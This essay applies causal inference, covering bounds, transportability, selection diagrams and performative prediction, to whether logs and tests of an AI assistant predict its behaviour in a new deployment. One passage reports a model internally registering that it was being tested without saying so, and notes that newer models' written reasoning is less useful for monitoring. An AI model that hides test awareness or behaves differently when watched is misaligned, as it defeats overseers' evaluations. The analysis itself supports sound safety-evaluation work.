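Here P_d(z) is how often z occurred in the source under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The first term is the lowest average utility d could have once z holds everywhere, because it assumes zero utility in every case where z did not occur. The bracket is the highest average utility d* could have, because it assumes maximum utility in every such case. If the first term is larger than the bracket, d has higher average utility than d* in every model that fits. If this is true of no decision d, then d* is best in some fitting models and another decision is best in others.

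#### Two models of one medical assistant

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients come in five equally common hidden types. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives the outcome with A and then with B, first as logged and then as two possible internal models predict it with blood pressure fixed.

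| Patient type | Logged blood pressure | Logged outcome (A / B) | Model 1, pressure fixed (A / B) | Model 2, pressure fixed (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models reproduce the log exactly. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Their predictions for the other three types can differ because nobody has seen those types at that pressure. An agent using model 1 would choose B, and one using model 2 would choose A.

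The log does limit each treatment's possible success rate after the change. With B, the 40% of patients who already had this blood pressure all did well, so its rate is between 40% and 100%. With A, half of those patients did well, so its rate is between 20% and 80%. The preference gap is one treatment's expected utility minus the other's. Its lower bound is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for B over A, and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for A over B. Both bounds are negative, so the observer cannot exclude either treatment.

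This would change if the new condition had been more common in the source. Keep the success rates at that blood pressure, 100% with B and 50% with A, and let q be the share of patients who had it. The lower bound for B over A is then

q − (0.5q + 1 − q) = 1.5q − 1

This gives −0.4 at q = 0.4 and a positive value when q is above two-thirds, in which case the record proves that the agent will not choose A.

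Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the internal model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two lower bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. Agents can learn the wrong goal, and with no assumption linking the agent's goal to the measured outcome, both bounds drop to −1 and give no information.

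The same happens if the observer knows that a mechanism will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record can then exclude any decision. Data from the target recover some of the lost information. Suppose the assistant moves to older patients and the observer knows only that the share with blood pressure 1 rises from 40% to 90%. The lower bounds for those patients are then −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B. The company with the pharmacists is in a similar position, because it knows only roughly how its users will differ.

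### What the log still rules out

The ranges in the medical example are bounds of a kind that James Robins and Charles Manski introduced in 1989 and 1990. For an outcome y and an imposed condition z,

P(y, z) ≤ P(y | do(z)) ≤ P(y, z) + 1 − P(z)

The log records what happened in the cases where z held. In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − P(z), the outcome under z could have been anything. The lower limit is the value if y would never have happened in those cases, and the upper limit is the value if it always would have. The interval's width is therefore 1 − P(z), and for every value inside it, some model fits the log and gives that value.

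Suppose harmful replies reached users in 0.1% of unreviewed conversations, and the company wants to know what the harm rate would be if it abolished review.

| Share of logged conversations without review | Lowest possible harm rate | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.099% | 1.099% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 10.09% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 90.01% |

More traffic does not narrow these intervals. The 90% row does rule out a prediction that a fifth of all conversations would end in harm. Bounds like these can settle coarse questions, such as which of two very different options is better, but they are nearly useless for certifying that a failure is rare. To show without further assumptions that the harm rate would stay below one in a thousand, the company would need a log in which more than 99.9% of conversations already went without review, and abolishing review would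 then change almost nothing. For a condition that never occurred, such as entering a prescription, the interval runs from 0% to 100%.

### Induction and engineering

Defenders of log-based evidence can object that the same reasoning would disqualify the operating record of every bridge, drug and aircraft. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of observed sunrises proves there will be another, and engineers rightly ignore doubt of that sort.

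The objection is partly correct. Ibeling and Icard compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that no method can learn from data without assuming something about where the data came from. If we assume that tomorrow's traffic will resemble today's, we have answered Hume for practical purposes, and each further day of logs makes the estimate for the same deployment more precise. But that assumption does not narrow the intervals in the table.

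The theorem therefore permits inference only with assumptions. Engineers make such inferences constantly. To certify a bridge, an engineer relies on mechanics and on tests that load steel until it breaks, rather than on the traffic record of a different bridge. The engineer also assumes that steel behaves the same way at the new site. Each of these claims about mechanisms rules out many rival models.

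Several kinds of assumption can help an analyst use a log to answer questions about interventions. Emadi shows that the log is essentially enough if the analyst knows which variables directly affect which, no hidden variable affects two of them at once, and every combination of values can occur. If there are hidden common causes, the log may not settle some of these questions, even if the analyst knows the causal diagram. Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can let the analyst infer even more. Ibeling and Icard note that observational data alone can recover the whole model when every mechanism is linear, the noise is not normally distributed, and there are no hidden common causes. Few people would describe a chat assistant that way. Assumptions about what two deployments share can also help, and selection diagrams and partial transportability are tools for using them.

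Operators of AI systems have an advantage here over doctors and economists, because they built much of what surrounds the model. Suppose the company wrote the rule that sends conversations to reviewers, and the rule uses only a risk score that the log records. A tenth of conversations score as risky. On a few randomly chosen days there were no reviewers, and 10% of the risky conversations on those days led to harm, against 0.1% of the others. The rate without review is then

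0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09%

The routing rule and the chance gap in staffing let us replace an interval about ten percentage points wide with a single estimate. But if the reviewers were actually absent because of a holiday, when people ask different questions, the estimate could be wrong and nothing in the log would show it.

The two models in the medical example were made up to disagree, but ordinary training can produce a similar ambiguity. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with images of three handwritten digits in which the color of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the labels based on shape in 26% of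 cases, as often as labels based on color would have. Perfect accuracy on the original images had not shown whether a network relied on shape or color.

The same team proves that no method restricted to observations can remove this kind of doubt, and offers a method that uses interventions. It starts with a set of candidate explanations, tries an edit on which they disagree, and discards those that the result contradicts. It repeats this until no permitted edit would separate the remaining candidates. With an average of 13.6 edits per image, the method certified what each network perceived across all permitted edits, provided that the true explanation was among the candidates.

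Chosen tasks can likewise reveal what an agent has learned about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at long sequences of goals, its choices encode the probabilities of its environment moving from one state to another. Their algorithm recovers these probabilities by giving the agent goals of the form "do A or B" and recording which option it pursues. For an agent that achieves at least 96% of the best possible success rate on every combination of up to 50 sub-goals, the algorithm recovers a probability of one half to within about 0.1. The proof requires that the agent fully observes its environment and that somebody selects the goals for this purpose. A log of user requests may not include such goals. If an agent is only known to pursue immediate results, no procedure can recover anything about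 these probabilities from its choices.

### Looking inside the model

A language model is easier to inspect than a patient's physiology, because its developer has every number in the network and can rerun it on any input. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, could therefore supply assumptions that no log contains. If researchers could show that a model calculates doses by the same internal steps whoever is asking, the company would have a reason to expect it to give pharmacists the same answers as the public.

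*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a technique for training one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild that state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. A hidden suspicion of being tested can make a model's behavior in a test a poor guide to its behavior in use. The technique might help by making that suspicion measurable.

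Researchers are a long way from a complete account of any large model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding these mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now focuses on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Tools that do this already underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe their Google DeepMind team's similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

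Another reason for the change, according to Lindsey, is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of their reasoning, logs of that reasoning rule out fewer competing explanations of what the models did.

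The same data can also fit more than one explanation of a network's internals. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against definite alternatives and ask whether the data identify it. Khanzadeh and colleagues ran into a related problem when a network bypassed an internal unit that all their candidate explanations relied on. Some certificates covering interventions on that unit became void without any warning, and twenty random checks exposed 69% of the void certificates.

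*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a more ambitious method being pursued by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its "hoped-for pipeline" would track structure as it forms during training and use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, even if no sample had ever shown one. The estimate would not rely on past records. It would still require a description of the inputs the model was going to receive, so the company would have to find out what pharmacists ask before using the estimator.

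## When results can be carried from one population to another

An assumption about what two deployments share can rule out many of the models that fit a log, sometimes enough to leave a single answer for the target deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when this happens. They call a result transportable if an analyst can compute it for the target from the source's data, passive observations of the target, and stated assumptions about which mechanisms the two share. They mainly had medicine in mind, where researchers run a trial in one city and want to know how the treatment would work in another city that they can only observe. But the method can also carry findings from one observational study to another, which is closer to what a developer does with a log.

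### Selection diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. For the pharmacists' assistant, a simple diagram would run from the type of user to the request, from the request to the reply, and from the reply to any harm. A selection diagram adds square nodes labeled S. The analyst draws an arrow from an S node to every variable whose mechanism or hidden causes might differ between the source and target populations.

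Opening the assistant to pharmacists adds an S node to the type of user. An S node on the reply would mean that the model might answer the same request differently in the new service. An S node on the harm would mean that the same reply might cause more or less harm there.

If no S node points to a variable, the analyst is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both populations. Leaving out a node is therefore a stronger assumption than including one, as Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variable selection for transportability*. An analyst could avoid these assumptions by adding an S node for every variable, but then nothing learned in the source population would apply to the target.

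### Three cases with the same figures

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where nobody has run a trial. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York.

In the first case, New Yorkers are older, and z is a person's age. If the cities differ only in their age distributions, each age group should respond to the treatment as it did in Los Angeles. The effect in New York is then

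P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

where the sum runs over the age groups. The first factor comes from the trial, and the second from New York's population records. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula.

The formula is valid if z is *S-admissible*, meaning that once the treatment is fixed and z is known, the diagram has no open path from any S node to the outcome. Among people of the same age who get the same treatment, knowing a person's city would then not improve a prediction of their outcome. The treatment must not affect z, and researchers must have measured z in both cities. Mehrotra and colleagues also require overlap, meaning that every age group found in New York must have had a chance of receiving the treatment in the trial.

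In the second case, z is a person's language skill. It has no effect on recovery, but it is correlated with age, which nobody measured. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the effect in New York is the same as in Los Angeles, and adjusting for language skill would introduce an error.

In the third case, z is a biological marker, such as a cholesterol level, which the treatment changes and which in turn affects the outcome. The cities differ in how strongly people's markers respond to the treatment. The analyst now has to weight the trial's results by how common each marker level is among New Yorkers who take the treatment:

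P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | x)

This works if no hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and their marker level.

Made-up figures show how far the answers can diverge. In the Los Angeles trial, half of the treated patients have z = 1. Of these, 30% recover, compared with 10% of the others, so the overall recovery rate among treated patients is 20%. In New York, z = 1 for 80% of all residents and for 90% of those who take the treatment.

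| What z is | What differs between the cities | Weights for the trial's results | Predicted recovery in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The age distribution | All New Yorkers (80/20) | 26% |
| Language skill | How early people acquire it | None: use the trial's average | 20% |
| A marker that the treatment changes | How the marker responds to treatment | New Yorkers who take the treatment (90/10) | 28% |

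The trial could help researchers identify the third case, because the marker would be more common in one arm than the other. No such check distinguishes the first two cases. Pearl and Bareinboim show that any distribution of treatment, outcome and z that the language-skill process can produce could also come from the age process. To choose between 26% and 20%, researchers have to know what z is and why it differs.

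### The three cases in a chat log

Suppose the company tracks one kind of failure, replies that state a dangerous dose. The log shows 1 such failure per 10,000 conversations with casual users and 20 per 10,000 with professionals, who ask harder questions. Casual users account for 90% of the conversations, so the overall rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per 10,000

In the new service, casual users will account for 40% of conversations and professionals for 60%. If the type of user works like age in the first case, the company should expect

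0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.4 per 10,000

The rate more than quadruples although the model is the same. The company can forecast this without observing any failures in the new service, because the only new information it needs is the mix of users. Log-based evidence therefore works here, provided the assumptions hold.

Breen and Pan (2026), in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, list the assumptions behind this kind of reweighting. The mechanisms that produce the outcome must be the same in both places. Researchers must have measured every characteristic that changes the size of the effect, in both the source and target populations. And people with the same characteristics must respond alike in both places. In their example, a car manufacturer tests a training program in one factory and wants to introduce it in another, where the workers' ages are different. Reweighting the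 results by age works only if workers of the same age benefit equally in both factories, an assumption Breen and Pan call "crucial, but untestable". Tests can reduce how much researchers must assume, but they can't eliminate the need for assumptions.

#### When the label is a proxy

The company may not know who its users are. Suppose it labels people as professionals when they use medical vocabulary, but the failures actually depend on what the user wants. The assistant fails 40 times in 10,000 when people want a dose calculated for a particular patient, and almost never when they want general information. In the log, calculations make up 2.5% of casual users' requests and 50% of professionals' requests. These shares produce the same failure rates as before, 1 per 10,000 for casual users and 20 for professionals, but the log does not record intent.

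Now suppose the new service asks people for their occupation when they sign up. This raises the share of conversations labeled professional from 10% to 60%, but the same people keep asking the same questions. As in the language-skill case, only the label has changed, so the rate stays at 2.9 and the company's forecast of 12.4 is more than four times the true rate.

The error can also go the other way. Perhaps the new professionals are hospital pharmacists at work, and 90% of their requests are calculations. Their failure rate is then 36 per 10,000, and the overall rate is

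0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 36 = 22 per 10,000

If they mostly look up reference information and only 10% of their requests are calculations, the overall rate is 2.8. In each of these situations, the company would see the same 40/60 split of labels and make the same forecast, and it could not distinguish the situations by collecting a larger log.

Mehrotra and colleagues found in simulations that adjusting for everything that differs between two populations is a poor way to guard against such mistakes. Adjusting for variables that affect the outcome made the estimates more precise, even if those variables did not differ between the populations, while adjusting for variables that differed but didn't affect the outcome made the estimates noisier. The company should therefore find out what makes the assistant fail, and record that, before it lists how pharmacists differ from the public.

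#### When users react to the assistant

In the marker case, the assistant changes something that in turn affects the harm, such as whether people check what they read. Suppose harm occurs in 10 of every 10,000 conversations when users don't check the reply, and in 1 of every 10,000 when they do. If the source population is the public, and half of them check, the rate there is 5.5 per 10,000.

Pharmacists say that they check 99% of the dose information they receive, which would bring the rate down to about 1.1. But people may check less when the information comes from a fluent assistant that is usually right. If a short trial in one hospital shows that pharmacists check only 70% of the assistant's replies, the forecast becomes

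0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 per 10,000

The trial only has to measure how often people check replies, so it doesn't have to run long enough to observe any harm. The forecast still assumes that a check prevents as much harm in a hospital as at home, and that no hidden factor drives both the checking and the harm. The second assumption would fail if people mainly checked the replies that looked odd.

#### When a tool changes how replies cause harm

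If the assistant starts to enter prescriptions itself, the way a wrong reply leads to patient injury changes. The diagram then has an S node on the harm, and reweighting the old log cannot correct for this because the log contains no examples of the new mechanism.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, identify the smallest diagram for which no transport formula exists. It has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden cause that affects both, and an S node on the outcome. They construct two models that agree on all possible observations and experiments in the source and all possible passive observations in the target. Yet imposing the treatment in the target always produces the outcome in one model and does so half the time in the other. They also give an algorithm that finds a transport formula for any selection diagram that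 has one, and otherwise reports the part of the diagram that prevents it. If the algorithm fails, this proves that the analyst needs more data or stronger assumptions.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes how different parts of a transport formula can come from different environments, none of which resembles the whole target. Suppose another hospital has tested prescribing software and found that its staff missed one wrong dose in ten. The company could combine this with its own forecast of 12.4 wrong doses per 10,000 conversations and expect 1.24 of them to reach a patient. It would have to assume that pharmacists catch this assistant's mistakes as often as the other software's. The figure would also leave out failures that only the tool makes possible, such as entering the right dose for the wrong patient.

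Combining studies in this way is different from averaging them. Pearl (2012) complains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that the usual methods for pooling studies amount to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". The average failure rate of five earlier deployments is little evidence about a sixth unless the analyst knows which mechanisms each of the five shares with the sixth.

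### What frozen weights guarantee

Defenders of log-based evidence have a strong counterargument to much of this. If the developer freezes a language model's weights (the numbers set in training) and keeps the same software and settings for generating text, the same full input produces the same distribution of outputs, regardless of who typed it or where. No S node can therefore point to the model's reply. This invariance holds by construction for a frozen model, whereas for human patients it is a hypothesis about biology that may be false.

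In Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, the formal version of this situation is called covariate shift: the inputs have a new distribution, but the link from input to outcome is unchanged. Writing c for the complete input, the failure rate in the target is

p_T = Σ P(failure | c) × P\*(c)

This is the first transport formula with the whole input in place of age. The proxy problem does not arise, because a user's intent can influence the reply only through the text the model receives.

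The guarantee is useful because it lets the company test any input directly, without waiting for a pharmacist to ask about a rare drug. If the company tested 2,000 questions collected from pharmacists and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 15 per 10,000, provided the questions were a random, independent sample of what pharmacists will ask. The company could do this in an afternoon without putting any patient at risk.

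But overlap is still missing for inputs that nobody has tried. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that predicting a complex system's behavior across many situations requires extensive and varied evidence, and that a few strong deviations can mean the system is much less safe overall than it seemed. The same problem affects findings about a model's internals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a steering vector, a change to a model's internal state that makes it more honest on one set of prompts. Developers would still have to find out whether the vector works on other prompts and in deployment.

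The guarantee also applies only to the full input, which includes the system prompt, the earlier messages and any documents that the software adds. Analysts usually sort conversations into broader categories, such as "questions about doses", and a category's failure rate depends on which questions are in it. A pharmacist's dose questions may be harder than the public's, so the category's rate can change even though the rate for every individual input stays the same. Inferring a stable rate per category from frozen weights therefore runs into the proxy problem again.

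The model's weights also don't determine what people do with a reply. "Ask your pharmacist" is a safe answer to a member of the public who asks about mixing two medicines, but it protects nobody if the person asking is a pharmacist.

Finally, developers soon change their systems. A new model version has new weights, so it needs a new argument for carrying over earlier results. Changes to the scaffolding, the software that prepares a model's inputs and carries out its actions, don't affect the weights but can alter both what the model receives and what its outputs do. Even if developers change nothing, users may adapt their requests to the model's behavior, so P\*(c) depends partly on the model itself.

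*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for any inference from a test to deployment: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent the deployment, and evidence that good results extend beyond the inputs in the test. Frozen weights make the first requirement easy to meet, but to meet the other two, the company still has to learn what pharmacists ask.

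### Worst-case bounds

The diagram and the data often don't determine a single answer, but they may still narrow the range of possible answers. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this partial transportability. They ask how high a system's error could be in the target population, given the source data and the mechanisms the analyst believes to be shared.

Finding the highest possible target error requires a search through every structural causal model that fits what is known, and the hidden variables in those models could take any form. The search becomes manageable when each variable has only a few possible values. If X and Y are both yes-or-no variables, Y can respond to X in just four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The hidden causes can only affect how often each response occurs, so a model reduces to a list of probabilities. The source data fix some combinations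 of these probabilities, and every shared mechanism adds an equation between source and target. A computer then looks for the highest target error that satisfies all the equations. The resulting bound is tight, meaning that some model consistent with everything known reaches it, so lowering it requires more data or another assumption. For larger problems, neural networks can approximate the search.

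Three classifiers, programs that predict a yes-or-no label, illustrate the method. They are given data from two sources and then applied to a target population in which some mechanisms have changed.

| What the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in one possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label's causes, plus a feature whose mechanism changes | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Only the label's causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
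| An effect of the label whose mechanism stays the same | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Choosing by past performance would favor the first classifier, which has the lowest error in both sources. In the target it does little better than chance, and in the worst target consistent with the assumptions its error reaches about 90%. The third classifier's worst-case error is about 5%. The bounds distinguish the two classifiers because the selection diagram contains information that the error rates do not.

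The team also tested image classifiers on handwritten digits whose color matched the label in 80% or 90% of cases. If the link between color and label could change, a classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of about 95%. A classifier trained on gray images could not use color, and its worst-case error was 25%.

These bounds are reliable only if the diagram is correct, and they can be too wide to be useful. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) counts a probability as partially transportable if the data and the diagram confine it to any range narrower than 0 to 1. A range from 0 to 0.99 would qualify, but it would be too wide to certify a system's behavior.

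The pharmacists' assistant shows how a bound can become useful. Suppose the company tests its frozen model on both kinds of request and confirms that it fails on 40 of every 10,000 dose calculations and almost never on general questions. The company knows that professionals will account for 60% of conversations, but not how often they will ask for calculations. If casual users behave as before, the overall failure rate must be between 0.4 per 10,000 (if professionals never ask for calculations) and 24.4 per 10,000 (if they always do). The company can therefore defend a claim that the rate will stay below 25 per 10,000, but not a claim that it will stay below 10. If interviews with pharmacists establish that between half and nine-tenths of their requests will be calculations, the range narrows to between 12.4 and 22 per 10,000.

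### The extrapolator's circle

If the company has to interview pharmacists before it can apply its log to them, it might do better to study only the pharmacists. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Extrapolation is worth doing only when there are limits on what researchers can learn about the target directly. But to justify it, they must show that source and target are alike in the ways that matter, which may require knowing what they wanted to infer. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, presents Steel's problem as a dilemma, because the extrapolation seems unjustified without tests in the target, but such tests seem to make the original study unnecessary.

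In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) argues that reweighting is circular in this way. Populations can differ in how common a characteristic is, how strongly it affects the outcome, and whether it plays the same causal role. Reweighting corrects only for how common it is. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school system and harm them in another, where classmates mock those who take them. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then make the forecast worse. To rule this out, researchers have to learn how extra lessons work in the second system, and an experiment that showed this might also measure the effect they wanted to predict.

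The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's work suggests why such differences are common. A cause usually produces its effect only with the help of other conditions, which she calls support factors. Free bed nets reduce malaria if people hang them properly over their beds, but Khosrowi notes that people in some places may use them for fishing. Breen and Pan cite Cartwright's argument that causal estimates often depend on a wider context the causal model leaves out. An S node can mark a suspected difference only in a variable the analyst thought to include. The answer "ask your pharmacist" depends on having a pharmacist to ask, so the pharmacist is a support factor, but a diagram of the public chat service would probably not show one.

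#### What the circle leaves standing

The circle is less damaging when the facts needed about the target take much less data to learn than the target's failure rate. The company needs a random sample of about 370 conversations to estimate the share of professionals in the new service to within five percentage points, and an error of that size changes the forecast failure rate by only about 1 per 10,000. Estimating a failure rate of 12.4 per 10,000 directly, to within 20%, would take about 77,000 conversations, roughly 95 of which would contain a dangerous dose. If the failure rates for each group do carry over, the company can use the old log to forecast the new rate with far less work and far fewer failures among its users.

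Steel's answer is that researchers need to compare only the steps of a mechanism where source and target are most likely to differ, especially late steps through which any effect has to pass. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, and nobody could ethically give it to people to see which animal they resemble, so researchers compared how the three species process it. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage, while rats and humans don't. Tests on human cells also showed damage like that in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude, without tracing the whole process in humans, that the rat was the better guide.

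Khosrowi accepts that this can work for aflatoxin but doubts that it helps with most policy questions. People in the target population had already eaten moldy food, and some had developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened there. A government that has never handed out bed nets has no data on what its people would do with them. Similarly, the company can't learn how the hospital's staff will treat prescriptions entered by an assistant they have never used by observing the hospital more closely beforehand.

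Another reply is to assume less. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, point out that the standard transport formula requires similar people to have the same outcomes in both populations, both with the treatment and without it. Clinical researchers have traditionally made the much weaker assumption that some measure of the effect carries over, such as the ratio of the two risks. The company might doubt that pharmacists will see the same failure rate as earlier professionals but still believe that a safety filter halves the rate for everyone. That belief would help it decide whether to install the filter, but not certify the resulting failure rate, because it would not know the rate being halved. Mehrotra and colleagues likewise show that carrying over the difference between two treatments can require fewer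 variables than carrying over the outcome under either one, but this does not help a developer who has to promise that failures stay below a limit.

Analysts also disagree about whether anyone can draw a trustworthy diagram. Breen and Pan are skeptical that social scientists can obtain a complete model of the mechanisms involved, because the social sciences have fewer well-established theories to build on than the natural sciences. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding suitable variables to adjust for when the diagram is unknown. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method needs background knowledge about where populations differ, but reply that any principled causal analysis of observational data needs similar knowledge. Drawing a diagram is still useful because it shows which knowledge is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it, but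 this gives no reason to believe that a particular diagram is correct.

Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately and drawing on evidence that is not statistical. Before handing out bed nets, researchers can try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. The company can go further by running its frozen model on real pharmacists' questions, connecting the assistant to a test copy of the hospital's records, and asking the staff how they would check its entries. The staff's answers will be the weakest evidence, since people often misjudge how they will behave.

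## When deployment changes the people and data being monitored

A transport formula needs facts about the target, such as the share of professionals among its users or how often they check a reply. In the simplest cases, the company can measure these facts before launch and rely on them afterwards, but people adjust to the tools they use. Pharmacists may stop asking questions that the assistant answers badly, ask harder ones if it does well, and check its replies less once they trust it. The log then comes from a population that the assistant has partly shaped.

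Economists studied this problem long before chat assistants existed. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the outcome y lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the published forecast ŷ through a response function, y = R(ŷ). If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = ŷ, and a forecast at that point comes true even after people respond to it.

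### Scoring a model on the data it brings about

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning and founded the field. In the paper, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Deploying model θ produces a distribution of data D(θ), and the *distribution map* is the rule that links every possible model to its distribution. In causal terms, D(θ) is the result of an intervention that sets the model to θ.

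Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ does on a piece of data z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that follow from its own deployment:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The *decoupled risk* scores one model on data from another:

DPR(θ, θ′) = average of ℓ(z; θ′) over z drawn from D(θ)

A developer who replays old conversations through a new model is estimating a decoupled risk, because the users in those conversations were reacting to the old model.

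A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from its deployment, no other model would have done better. Retraining a stable model on its own log produces the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the model sees a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability of heads is

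1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of X itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. This example uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 and covers only tosses with X = +1, since the others mirror them. With no forecast (θ = 0), the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Training a model on those tosses gives θ = 0.20, which forecasts 70%. Once that model is in use, its forecast raises the rate of heads to 75%.

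| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual heads once in use | Performative risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static solution, μ | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable point, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its forecasts are ten points too high, because its bold forecasts make the coin more predictable and that outweighs the error. An analyst who only checked whether forecasts matched outcomes would approve the stable model and flag the optimal one.

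Suppose the stable model is in use and the analyst scores θ = 0.40 on its log. The decoupled risk is 0.197, higher than the stable model's 0.179, so the analyst rejects the switch, even though it would have lowered the risk to 0.170. More tosses would not correct the mistake, because they would all come from a coin that lands heads 77% of the time.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower performative risk, *learning*, which fits current data better, and *steering*, which moves the data to a distribution where the loss is smaller. In the switch to θ = 0.40, the fit to current data gets worse by 0.018, but steering lowers the risk by 0.027. "Optimal" therefore refers only to the loss. For example, an assistant could reach a low failure rate because people had stopped asking it anything difficult.

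### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the coin example, each round of retraining gives a new θ of 0.2 + 0.25 × (old θ). Starting from zero, the sequence is 0.20, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656 and so on, and it approaches the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under three assumptions about the product.

The distribution map must be *ε-sensitive*:

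W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other as if they were piles of soil. For a product, the assumption means that a small update has only a small effect on who uses it and what they do. Cutoffs often break this assumption. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin that predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can substantially change a student's prospects.

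The loss must also be *smooth*. Its gradient, which sets the direction of retraining, can change with the data and the parameters at a rate of at most β, so a slight change in the conversations should not sharply change the next update. And the loss must be *strongly convex*, curving upward at a rate of at least γ, so that any dataset has one clearly best model. Simple statistical models can satisfy this last condition, but large neural networks generally don't, because many different settings of their weights fit the same data about equally well.

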